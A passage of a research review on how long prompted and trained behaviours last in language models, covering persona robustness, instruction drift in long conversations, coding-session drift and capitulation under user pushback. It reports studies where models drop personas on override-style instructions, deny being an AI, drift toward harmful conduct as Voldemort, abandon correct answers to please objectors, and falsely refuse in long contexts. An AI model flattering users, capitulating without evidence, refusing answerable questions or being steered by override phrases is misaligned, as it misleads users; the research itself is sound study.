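For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of responses labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of the sarcastic model's responses that the classifier labels sarcastic. If the models all go back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, the classifier can only guess, and F1 falls towards 0.09.

Prompted personas were the least robust and often reverted to the ordinary assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained personas were the most robust on average, ahead of those trained with distillation alone.

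The wording of the eight instructions accounts for some of that lead. One is "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." The persona is the trained model's default behaviour, so a trained model that stays sarcastic is following the instruction. Another tells the model to ignore previous stylistic instructions, but only the prompted model has any. A third asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which the trained model has to disobey to stay in character. Maiya and colleagues report the average across all eight, which doesn't show how the trained models did on the harder ones. The lead is still useful to a developer whose users type such instructions.

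The trained models also had an advantage because they learned from GLM 4.5 Air's portrayal of each persona, while the prompted models had only the constitution. Li and Gu avoided this problem in their abstention study by using the same model as teacher and student.

A second test started the conversation out of character. The original model answered a question, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. These are the F1 scores for that reply:

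| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After one ordinary reply in the context, some of the distilled models shifted back towards the ordinary assistant persona. This was much rarer in models that also had introspection training. The test did not include prompted models, so it only compares two amounts of training. It also covers only one follow-up, whereas *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that even a model's default persona can drift over a conversation.

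Outside chat, the trained personas were much weaker. The forum post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* used the same models and classifiers, and found F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.94 on ordinary chat prompts. The scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55 when the models wrote an email as part of a task using software tools. Some of the drop may come from the classifiers, which were trained on chat replies. A reader also suggested that a model may hold back its character in an email. This test did not include prompted personas either.

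Training the models on a persona that tells hard truths did not make them more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% and Llama's from 45.9% to 42.9%, while Gemma's barely changed. If a persona whose description mentions honesty lasts, that is therefore poor evidence that the model has a lasting habit of honesty.

### Personascope

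In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues published *Personascope*, a set of tests for how deeply a model adopts a persona, and found the opposite result on GPT-4.1. They gave the model the personas of Stalin and of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. One version of each persona used a two-sentence system prompt, and another used plain fine-tuning, without a stage like introspection.

Every combination of model, persona and method went through 30 test items, with GPT-4.1 also acting as judge. Five measures of identity make up a score called persona-adoption depth. They cover how often the model names itself as the persona, denies being an AI, denies playing a role, keeps the identity under pressure, and puts the persona ahead of the assistant when asked how the two relate. One of the pressure items asks the model to step out of any character and say who it is as a language model. A second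 score, value drift, measures how far the persona moves the model's behaviour towards harm. The results for Voldemort were:

| Method | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, persona tied to a tag in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The system prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure, for both personas. Its average was 0.99. If the five measures count equally, none of them can be below about 0.92, so the prompted model nearly always stayed in character when told to step out of it. But the least effective method in the table, putting examples in the context, is also a form of prompting, and its scores differ more from the system prompt's than plain fine-tuning's do.

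Berczi and colleagues took just 32 samples per measure for the four Voldemort versions and eight for most others. Only two personas had a fine-tuned version, and the error margins don't include variation between training runs. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the depth scores by at most 0.01.

Rewording the system prompt made little difference as long as it still told the model to stay in character, and depth stayed between 0.91 and 0.99. With the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." alone, depth was 0.85, but value drift fell from 0.64 to 0.18. The name was enough for the model to claim the identity, but most of the change in its conduct depended on the instruction to answer in character.

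Rewording the test questions changed the scores far more. On one question, the version with the tag scored 0.80 when the wording led it towards the answer and 0.00 when the wording was open. Berczi and colleagues used the open wordings for their main results, but scores this sensitive to wording are a weak basis for ranking methods that score close together.

Persona depth also depended on the model. With the Voldemort system prompt, it was 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude rarely refused the identity questions and mostly answered them as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character training suppresses the prompted persona, but they had no copy of Claude without that training for comparison. If they are right, Claude's trained persona outlasted the prompted one. A follow-up post, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?*,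 found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the identity of the Chinese assistant Kimi in all ten runs, so Claude's resistance may depend on which character the prompt asks for.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

A reader of the *Personascope* post pointed out the conflict with Open Character Training and asked whether larger models are better at following system prompts. Maiya and colleagues used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4.1 is presumably much larger. Very small models do have trouble with prompted characters. In *Profile-LLM* (2025), prompts brought out personality traits in a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters but not in one with 1 billion.

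However, models of the sizes that Maiya and colleagues used take on a prompted persona easily. With only a system prompt, Qwen 3 8B identified itself as the historical figure in 96.3% of the answers that Sturgeon and colleagues collected, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 100%. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make models favour either logic ("Thinking") or personal values ("Feeling") on a personality questionnaire. In the three models tested with both prompting and DPO training, all of 7 billion parameters or fewer, prompting raised the share of Feeling choices to 87–96% and training raised it to 54–83%. If size explains the conflict, it must do so by helping a model keep a persona after somebody tells it to stop. None of these studies tested that in the same way on small and large models.

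Skill at following prompts is a separate explanation, and it could make a prompted persona either more or less persistent. When told to "stop role-playing", a model will drop the persona if it gives priority to the latest message, but keep it if it ranks the system prompt above the user. The Voldemort prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer all later questions in character, which should help it resist. That clause cannot fully explain the result, because the bare name still produced a greater depth than plain fine-tuning did. Developers' training also affects this skill. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make a model less faithful to a prompted character. The models in these studies differ in size, developer and training, so the data cannot separate the effect of skill from that of size.

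The training recipe is the only explanation that the data can isolate. Sturgeon and colleagues applied both plain fine-tuning and Open Character Training to the same two models. They had each model state something false that the historical figure it was playing would have believed, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama 3.3 70B stood by the claim 14.2% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 62.3% after Open Character Training. For Qwen 3 8B, the rates were 17.3% and 41.6%. Models with only a prompt abandoned the claim more often than the plainly fine-tuned ones. *Personascope* therefore compared the system prompt with a weak form of training, and Open Character Training keeps its advantage in a large model.

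The comparison measures only what training adds to a prompt, because the trained models kept the persona's system prompt during the test. The challenge also disputes a claim but doesn't tell the model to drop its role. The beliefs that the fuller training made more durable were false. The fully trained Llama model was still selective, defending only 13.5% of false claims that its historical figure would have rejected. A developer who wants a model to hold correct answers would need training that makes it similarly selective, but based on whether claims are true.

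Lighter training can lose most of its effect when a prompt opposes it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a choice between machines with long and short track records. The untreated model chose the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time and the model trained for Feeling 31.3%, a difference of 43 points. When both were prompted for Thinking, the rates were 78.6% and 66.3%, so the difference shrank to 12.3 points, about 29% of its original size. Liu and colleagues did not test a prompted preference against an opposing prompt, so there is no comparable figure for prompting. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also tests training against opposing prompts, and its trained model lost less than the baseline did under harmful personas.

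The training recipe can account for why fine-tuning did poorly in *Personascope*, but not for why prompts failed on small models and held almost perfectly on GPT-4.1. The choice of test may explain part of that difference. The classifier in Open Character Training judged the manner of replies to everyday requests, while persona-adoption depth is measured mostly by asking the model who it is. Models readily accept a new identity, but their behaviour changes unevenly. In the follow-up to *Personascope*, 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a new identity produced acceptance at least 90% of the time. When told it was Claude, GLM 5.2 openly answered questions on subjects censored in China 85% of the time, up from 17%, while Qwen3-235B stayed at zero. Prompted personas could therefore look more robust in tests of identity than in tests of manner. However, the Voldemort prompt also produced more value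 drift than plain fine-tuning, on items that test conduct but don't include an instruction to stop playing the persona.

The studies also tested different kinds of persona. Maiya and colleagues mostly tested manners, while Berczi and colleagues tested named characters that the model already knew a great deal about. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, but they report scores only for prompting and steering. They also assigned fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4 as the strong baseline for prompting, so a gap between those two could come from the models alone. The fair comparison is between prompting and steering on Llama, where steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting, but 51.4 against 89.1 for public figures such as Marie Curie. Steering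 is not training, but the gap is a reason for caution when comparing results across kinds of persona. Habits like hedging or abstaining are probably closer to manners than to named characters.

An experiment would separate several of these explanations by giving the eight instructions from Open Character Training to prompted and fully trained versions of both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. If the prompted persona failed only on the smaller model, the likely cause would be size or skill at following prompts. If it failed on both, the near-perfect score on GPT-4.1 would probably be due more to the questions in *Personascope* or to GPT-4.1 itself.

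## Experiments with long conversations

In the persona experiments, someone told the model to drop its habit. A habit can also weaken without such a request, just because the conversation has become long. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with instructions about format, style or character, and much less often with hedging or abstention.

### Why an instruction might fade

The usual explanation for instruction drift involves attention, the part of a language model that draws on earlier text when the model writes its next token. A model has many attention heads, and each one gives every earlier token a weight:

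weight of token j = exp(s_j) ÷ [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_t)]

Here t is the number of tokens so far, and s_j is a score for how relevant token j is at this point. The weights always add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others.

If every token had the same attention score, a 200-token instruction would get 20% of the attention weight in a context of 1,000 tokens but 1% in a context of 20,000, even though the whole instruction would still be in the context.

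Real attention isn't uniform, so length alone doesn't determine how much an instruction counts. The scores also depend on the tokens themselves and on what each head learned to attend to in training. If every instruction token scores 2.3 higher than the other tokens, each gets ten times the weight of any other token, and the instruction's share is 71% in the short context and 9% in the long one. An advantage of 3.2 would keep the share near 20% even at 20,000 tokens. A head might also give the drug assistant's line about probabilities almost no weight for most of an answer and much more at the end, where the probability belongs.

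Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that instructions fade because attention to them decays. To measure drift, they had two copies of the same chatbot, one playing the user and the other under test, talk for eight rounds of one message each. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test the second copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a test question and had a program score the reply, for instance by how likely it was to be in French. They left the test replies out of the conversation, so one test couldn't affect the next.

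Li and colleagues averaged results from 200 conversations with Llama 2 70B, using 100 system prompts about answer formats, characters, languages, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. Compliance fell significantly within eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages, so some of the drift may be imitation. However, after repeating the test with an empty system prompt for the partner, Li and colleagues concluded that the partner's instruction did not cause the drift.

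Li and colleagues then tracked attention in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, and showed the result for one attention head over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention were uniform, the share would shrink smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. For a simplified model, they proved that the tokens a model writes stay within a narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while arbitrary tokens from a user widen that range. If this carries over to real models, a long answer weakens an instruction's effect less than a new message from the user does.

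Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had only shown drift and attention decay occurring together. They tested the link with a fix called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down everything else. At k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Split-softmax reduced drift in Llama 2 70B. This is consistent with attention decay causing drift, but extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it. Applying split-softmax more strongly also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

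### Prompted rules over 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 newer models in much longer conversations. They collected 1,446 rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and wrote 50 questions for each of 200 simulated users. Each model answered a user's 50 questions in order, and another model judged whether each reply obeyed every rule in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

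| Rules in force | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| One, given on turn 1 | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given on turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% fall is partly due to the number of rules, which rose from one to three. But as soon as the third rule was added, accuracy dropped below that of models that had received all three on turn 1, even though both groups had by then had the same number of rules and turns. Adding rules one at a time therefore lowers accuracy in itself, perhaps because new rules displace the old ones.

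In another version, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each replacement brought accuracy back to its turn 1 level, even at turn 41. The models could therefore still follow new instructions late in the conversation but had trouble with older ones. After a replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had at the start.

Some of these conversations may have exceeded the model's context window, in which case the software dropped the oldest turns, possibly including the rule itself. This can't explain the 27% fall in the last row of the table, where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns. But the number of active rules varied in that row, so the fall isn't purely an effect of length.

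In a separate check, the judge wrongly marked about 12% of compliant replies as failures. That lowers the scores but wouldn't by itself make them fall over time. Canaverde and colleagues discarded rules that models tend to follow without being told. The same model without the instruction would therefore have scored low, at least in short conversations, so most of the decline probably came from the instruction losing its effect.

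### A conflicting result at 4 to 10 turns

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found that conversation length had no effect across four to ten user turns. They tested 14 models on format rules that a program could check, such as using a keyword at an exact position, and scored only the final reply. Models obeyed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last message.

The shorter range probably isn't a sufficient explanation, because accuracy in *SEQUOR* was already falling in the five or ten turns between one replacement and the next. A more important difference may be that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the earlier replies in *COMPLEXIF* in advance, so the tested model's own lapses never entered the conversation. In *SEQUOR*, a reply that broke a rule stayed in the context, where the model could copy it. Neither study tested this explanation. The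 rules in *COMPLEXIF* were also so hard that models obeyed only 37.5% of them on average, which left less room for a decline.

Adding rules did hurt performance. The share of tasks on which a model obeyed every rule fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The chance of obeying any particular rule barely changed, so Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of meeting several demands at once.

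Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested many more rules at once, from 10 to 160 for a single short essay. Most of the rules required or banned particular words. With ten rules, five models followed every rule in 59% to 94% of essays. With 40 rules, the range was 9% to 31%, and with 80 no model exceeded 2%. Small error rates can cause this drop. If a model obeys each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it obeys all ten rules 60% of the time and all 80 less than 2% of the time. A hospital that adds its line about probabilities to a system prompt with 80 other rules should expect the model to break at least one rule in almost every reply, even on the first turn, though Eliav's figures don't show which rule it would break.

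### Which instructions last

Language models can recall simple facts for far more than 50 turns. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts or rules, such as a project's codename, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text per turn. Both models still had all 12 right at the last turn reported, which was turn 142 for GPT-4o, when the researchers stopped it, and turn 200 for DeepSeek. When the user casually changed the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification.

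This test was easier than *SEQUOR* in one important way, because the model had to summarise the session or answer a question about it on every turn. It often restated the facts word for word, so it could copy them from its recent replies. The test also measured recall more than behaviour. A model may be able to repeat "give a probability after every answer" on request and still leave the probability out. In the same study, even without a long conversation, GPT-4o listed only five challenges in AI alignment when the prompt asked for at least eight.

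Work on software agents, which write and run code over many steps, gives a more direct estimate of how much of an instruction's effect remains. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measures how much more often a model obeys a rule when it is in the instructions than when it is missing. About three fifths of this effect remained with 15,000 tokens of context, and about two fifths with 40,000. If attention were uniform, the rule's share of it would fall by more than 60% between those two lengths, but the rule's effect fell by only about a third. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an exploratory finding of a similar pattern in 1,650 sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, where the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions.

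The type of rule matters even in short conversations. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot for guided reflection whose system prompt had countable rules, such as length limits, and rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. The chatbot's behaviour changed when the countable rules changed. It validated people in 84% of cases under a mild caution and 52% under a firmer one, though the participants also differed, and the instruction to challenge people had no effect. *COMPLEXIF* seems to contradict this, because its models followed 90.6% of instructions about tone, persona, scope and similar matters, a far higher share than for format rules. A likely reason is that keeping a persona fits a model's training and challenging a user conflicts with it.

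By this measure, epistemic discipline includes different kinds of rules. "Give a probability after each answer" is a rule that can be checked by counting. "Don't agree unless the evidence supports it" is closer to the rule that the reflection chatbot ignored, and models may follow it poorly from the start.

### Honesty in a long context

Eliav also ran one of the few tests of honesty at different context lengths. The model received a document about an invented universe, between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens long, and answered questions about it. Some questions asked for a fact in the document, and others asked for a fact that it did not contain. The rest asked the model to confirm a false statement, for example that a star was 500,000 km wide when the document gave its width as 412,000 km.

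No model invented an answer in any of the 5,760 replies about missing facts. Agreement with false statements never exceeded 8.3% for any combination of model, length and document format. On those two measures, honesty looks almost perfectly durable. But the models increasingly refused to answer, as their refusal rates on the false statements show:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
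|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested | not tested |

These refusals are false abstentions, because the document contained the correct figure. Claude Haiku refused 70.4% of the false-statement questions at 64,000 tokens, even though every model answered at least 98% of direct questions correctly at that length. Haiku could evidently find facts in a document that long, but it usually did not use them to correct the user.

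The refusals also make the perfect score on missing facts weaker evidence that the model checked the document since, as Eliav acknowledges, a model that declined every question would get the same score. The experiment used a single question and a long document, with no conversation, and did not compare a prompted habit with a trained one. It does show that a long context can make a model too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

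Longer inputs can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. Ma and Liu cite an experiment by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by between 14% and 85% as the input grew, even though the models could still recite all the evidence they needed. Suppose the drug assistant attaches 80% to every answer and its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, although its way of stating confidence hasn't changed. A disciplined model would have lowered its confidence. Researchers testing long conversations therefore have to report accuracy alongside calibration to distinguish a lost habit from one that didn't adjust to harder conditions.

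The content of a conversation may matter more than its length. Eliav's review of earlier work describes 80,433 trials in which Prasad tested how readily six models agree with a user. Conversation length reliably affected agreement only in models with fewer than roughly 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the earlier messages contained mostly agreement or mostly correction made a considerably larger difference.

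### Trained behaviour also moves

A trained habit has no instruction to lose among thousands of other tokens, but it can still change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* tracks this inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first recorded each model's internal activity while it answered questions as its ordinary self and while it played up to 275 other characters, such as a ghost or a jester. They then defined a direction from the other characters towards the ordinary assistant:

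axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity in other roles

Projecting the activity during a reply onto this axis measures how close the model is to its default persona, without anyone having to judge the text.

Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt, so whatever persona they had came from training. They stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models and with all three of the models that played users.

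The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, so the pattern doesn't look like steady decay. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature, including one complaint that it was "still hedging", moved it away from the assistant. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept it in place.

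Models that were further from the assistant persona on the axis on one turn were moderately more likely to give a harmful answer on the next. When the researchers kept the models' activity from falling below a typical level on the axis, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. But the study didn't measure calibration or abstention, so a model could move away from the assistant persona and still admit what it doesn't know.

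Models also influence each other's manner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates in which system prompts told one model to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started out similar to those of other models and gradually formed a distinct cluster. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role. When two different models debated, each became more like its partner, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Both a model's training and its conversation partner therefore seem to shape where a long conversation ends up.

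### Drift in coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied the trained manner of 23 models after part of a long working session. They used three real sessions with Claude Code, the longest of which had 9,643 turns. At chosen points they copied the conversation, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question wouldn't affect later tests.

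A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that hedged, for example by saying that the model has no preferences, scored high, and one that firmly declared a preference scored low. To separate the effect of the session from that of length, Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

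The gap ranged from −0.15 to 1.00 on questions about coding and the model itself, and it was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no drift. Because the filler was as long as the session text, the gap must come from the text's content. Some models had already drifted after one turn of the session, others drifted after tens of turns, and one didn't drift at all in the first 1,500 turns. Claude Code sometimes replaces old messages with a summary to save space, but this didn't reliably reset the drift.

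The result is limited evidence about long conversations because the models received passages of about 30,000 characters, far less than a full session of thousands of turns. The scores also depend on the judge, a Claude model, which agreed only moderately with GPT-5. However, simple counts of features such as hedges and paragraph breaks showed a similar pattern.

The hedges in *ContextEcho* also have little to do with evidence. A model that stops saying it has no favourite programming language may still be careful about drug doses. The study does show that a manner instilled by training can change in response to ordinary working text, without any instruction to do so.

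### What reminders restore

A single reminder in the prompt reversed most of this drift from trained habits. Ding and colleagues inserted about 80 tokens before the test question, containing a one-sentence reminder of the model's identity and an example of a terse reply. Scores rose nearly to the maximum for almost all of the 23 models, and the effect didn't measurably fade over later turns without a reminder. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had not drifted, so it seems to strengthen the assistant's manner in general, whatever the cause of the drift.

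For prompted habits, the wording of the reminder matters more than its timing. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, half of them written by the student. Every four turns, judges rated the student's symptoms on 18 items. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder with no reminder at all:

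| Reminder | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona prompt again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

Sending reminders only when the judges detected drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule. The 87% figure should be read with some caution, because the model that wrote the new instructions had access to the ratings on the same 18 items that the researchers used to measure success, so it could steer the student towards doing well on those items. For the drug assistant, the equivalent would be a second model that detects missing probabilities and asks for them. That model could easily detect a missing probability, but it would need to know the right answer to detect one that is too high.

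Earlier work cited by Leins and colleagues found that models can describe their persona correctly when asked, even after it has faded from their spontaneous behaviour. Asking the drug assistant whether it still gives probabilities would therefore be a poor check. Leins and colleagues also mention training as an alternative. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over whole conversations, rewarding consistency with the persona, and cut inconsistency by more than 55%. The reminder study used a different measure, so the two percentages don't show which method works better.

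Reminders take up space in the context. If a model attended equally to every token, repeating a 200-token instruction after every 800 tokens of conversation would keep the instruction's share of attention at 20% indefinitely, but would make the input 25% longer than the conversation alone. Leins and colleagues kept reminders from accumulating by deleting each one after the next reply. Targeted reminders need far more computation, since several models have to rate the conversation and another has to write the instruction.

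Repeating the system prompt can also reduce the quality of answers. When Li and colleagues repeated it more often, Llama 2 70B followed it better but did worse on MMLU. At a similar loss of accuracy, repetition worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation and worse early on. Both results come from an old model and only five system prompts, so the size of the loss in current models is uncertain.

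### How much of this concerns uncertainty

Almost all the evidence on prompted habits concerns format, style or character. *SEQUOR* deliberately left out rules about the content of a reply, and *COMPLEXIF*'s finding that length had no effect applies only to format rules. Neither paper shows whether a model's confidence still tracks its accuracy at turn 50.

Of these experiments, Eliav's questions about missing facts and false statements come closest to testing epistemic discipline, but they involve no conversation. Ma and Liu's codename example involves a conversation, but it is a single anecdote about a fact the model could look up. The trained behaviour in *The Assistant Axis* and *ContextEcho* is mostly persona, including how a model describes itself.

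None of these studies tests a prompted and a trained version of the same epistemic habit in the same long context. *ContextEcho* comes closest because it also tested a prompted rule, to output one command with no introduction, after the same session text. Compliance dropped sharply in the four Anthropic models, and their replies became at least about ten times longer, while models from other developers that didn't share Claude's manner were unaffected. Because the rule came at the end of the context, right before the reply, the test shows that a long session can weaken even a new instruction but doesn't measure how long an instruction given earlier lasts.

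The same copying technique would work for abstention. Li and Gu already have untreated, prompted and trained versions of Qwen3-4B. Researchers could give each version the same conversation, copy it at several lengths, and ask the copies a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The prompted version would get its instruction only at the start. Each version would also need a run with neutral filler, to separate the effect of length from the effect of the conversation's content.

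## Experiments with users who push back

In most of the long conversations described so far, nobody told the model it was wrong. An objection is more direct pressure, and testing it takes only two turns. (Ren and colleagues' honesty test put its pressure in the opening prompt.) Researchers have tried objections on many ordinary models and on some trained to resist them, but rarely on a prompted and a trained version of the same model.

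### The usual experiment

In these experiments, the model answers a question, the experimenter sends a scripted objection such as "Are you sure?", and the model answers again. The capitulation rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Some experimenters also record the model's confidence before and after the objection. Many researchers call capitulation sycophancy, a broader term for siding with the user regardless of the evidence.

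In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on trivia questions with four styles of objection. After an objection, the models changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a model with 90 correct answers out of 100 would lose about 38 of them and gain one. Objecting would improve accuracy only if the model initially answered less than about 24% of the questions correctly.

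Larger and newer models also abandon correct answers under pressure. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked five reasoning models about images and then pressed them to accept a wrong answer. The models had all answered correctly without pressure. Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer 10.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 23.6%, GPT-5.4 Mini 44.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51.2% and Mistral Small 4 54.5%. A bare statement of the wrong answer usually moved the models more than a claim of authority did.

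These rates depend heavily on what the user says, and also on how replies are graded. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while an explicit false objection changed 15–34%. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five wordings for each type of objection and showed that an earlier finding about which type worked best on Llama 1B depended on the wording. Aamir and Bin Adil found that a program that only checks whether the correct answer appears in the reply underestimates capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points, since it would mark "You're right, it isn't Oslo" as correct when the answer is Oslo.

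### When changing an answer is right

A low capitulation rate is no use if the model also ignores good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measure two rates:

yielding rate = correct answers that turn wrong under pressure ÷ initially correct answers

updating rate = wrong answers that turn correct after evidence ÷ initially wrong answers

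In the pressure message, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The evidence message contains a reference note. In one example, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, reads a note about Max Bruch's concerto and corrects itself.

Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 70.5% of the time on average and updated 60.7% of the time, while Qwen3 8B yielded 17.1% of the time and updated 53.7%. When Ma, Zou and colleagues presented the same note as the user's own opinion, all four models updated 7 to 15 points less often. A nurse who paraphrases a drug label from memory may therefore influence a model less than one who pastes it in.

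Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a model's change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by correctness alone, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless objection is sometimes right. They gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the same false claim from different sources. The models followed an apparently credible source far more often than the user, and did so more when the source's stated record of accuracy was better.

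Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This suggests that models capitulate largely because they give an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, and much less to please the person who made it. If so, prompting or training a model to discount what users tell it could also make it discount justified corrections.

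### Calibration after an objection

A model that changes its answer can still be well calibrated. Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose turn-by-turn calibration error (ECE@T) appeared earlier, tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After the model's first answer, they sent one of eight messages at random each turn. Some only expressed doubt, while others appealed to majority opinion, insulted the answer or suggested a different one. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns, so later turns include only conversations in which the model had not yet changed its answer.

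The first objection raised the ECE of stated confidence in eight of the nine pairings of a model with a question set, and the average change across all nine was about 11 points. The probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer also became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where this probability rose after the objection, the model had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

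Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained two calibrators, DCal and MTCal. Each is a probe of the language model's internal activity that outputs a confidence score. The language model itself stays frozen. These are the errors on trivia questions (TriviaQA), before and after the first objection:

| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model when prompted | 21.96% → 41.72% | 43.58% → 58.23% | 26.41% → 30.92% |
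| Probability of the answer's words | 6.43% → 26.41% | 24.10% → 33.38% | 10.20% → 15.46% |
| DCal | 6.60% → 21.29% | 7.98% → 14.48% | 14.67% → 16.42% |
| MTCal | 5.04% → 2.31% | 7.72% → 3.05% | 8.33% → 9.15% |

It would be natural to assume that DCal failed because it had seen only single questions. In fact both probes learned from the same multi-turn conversations, and only their objectives differ. DCal minimises the error over all turns pooled together, whereas MTCal minimises it on each turn separately:

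MTCal loss = average over conversations and turns of (share correct in the answer's group on that turn − c)²

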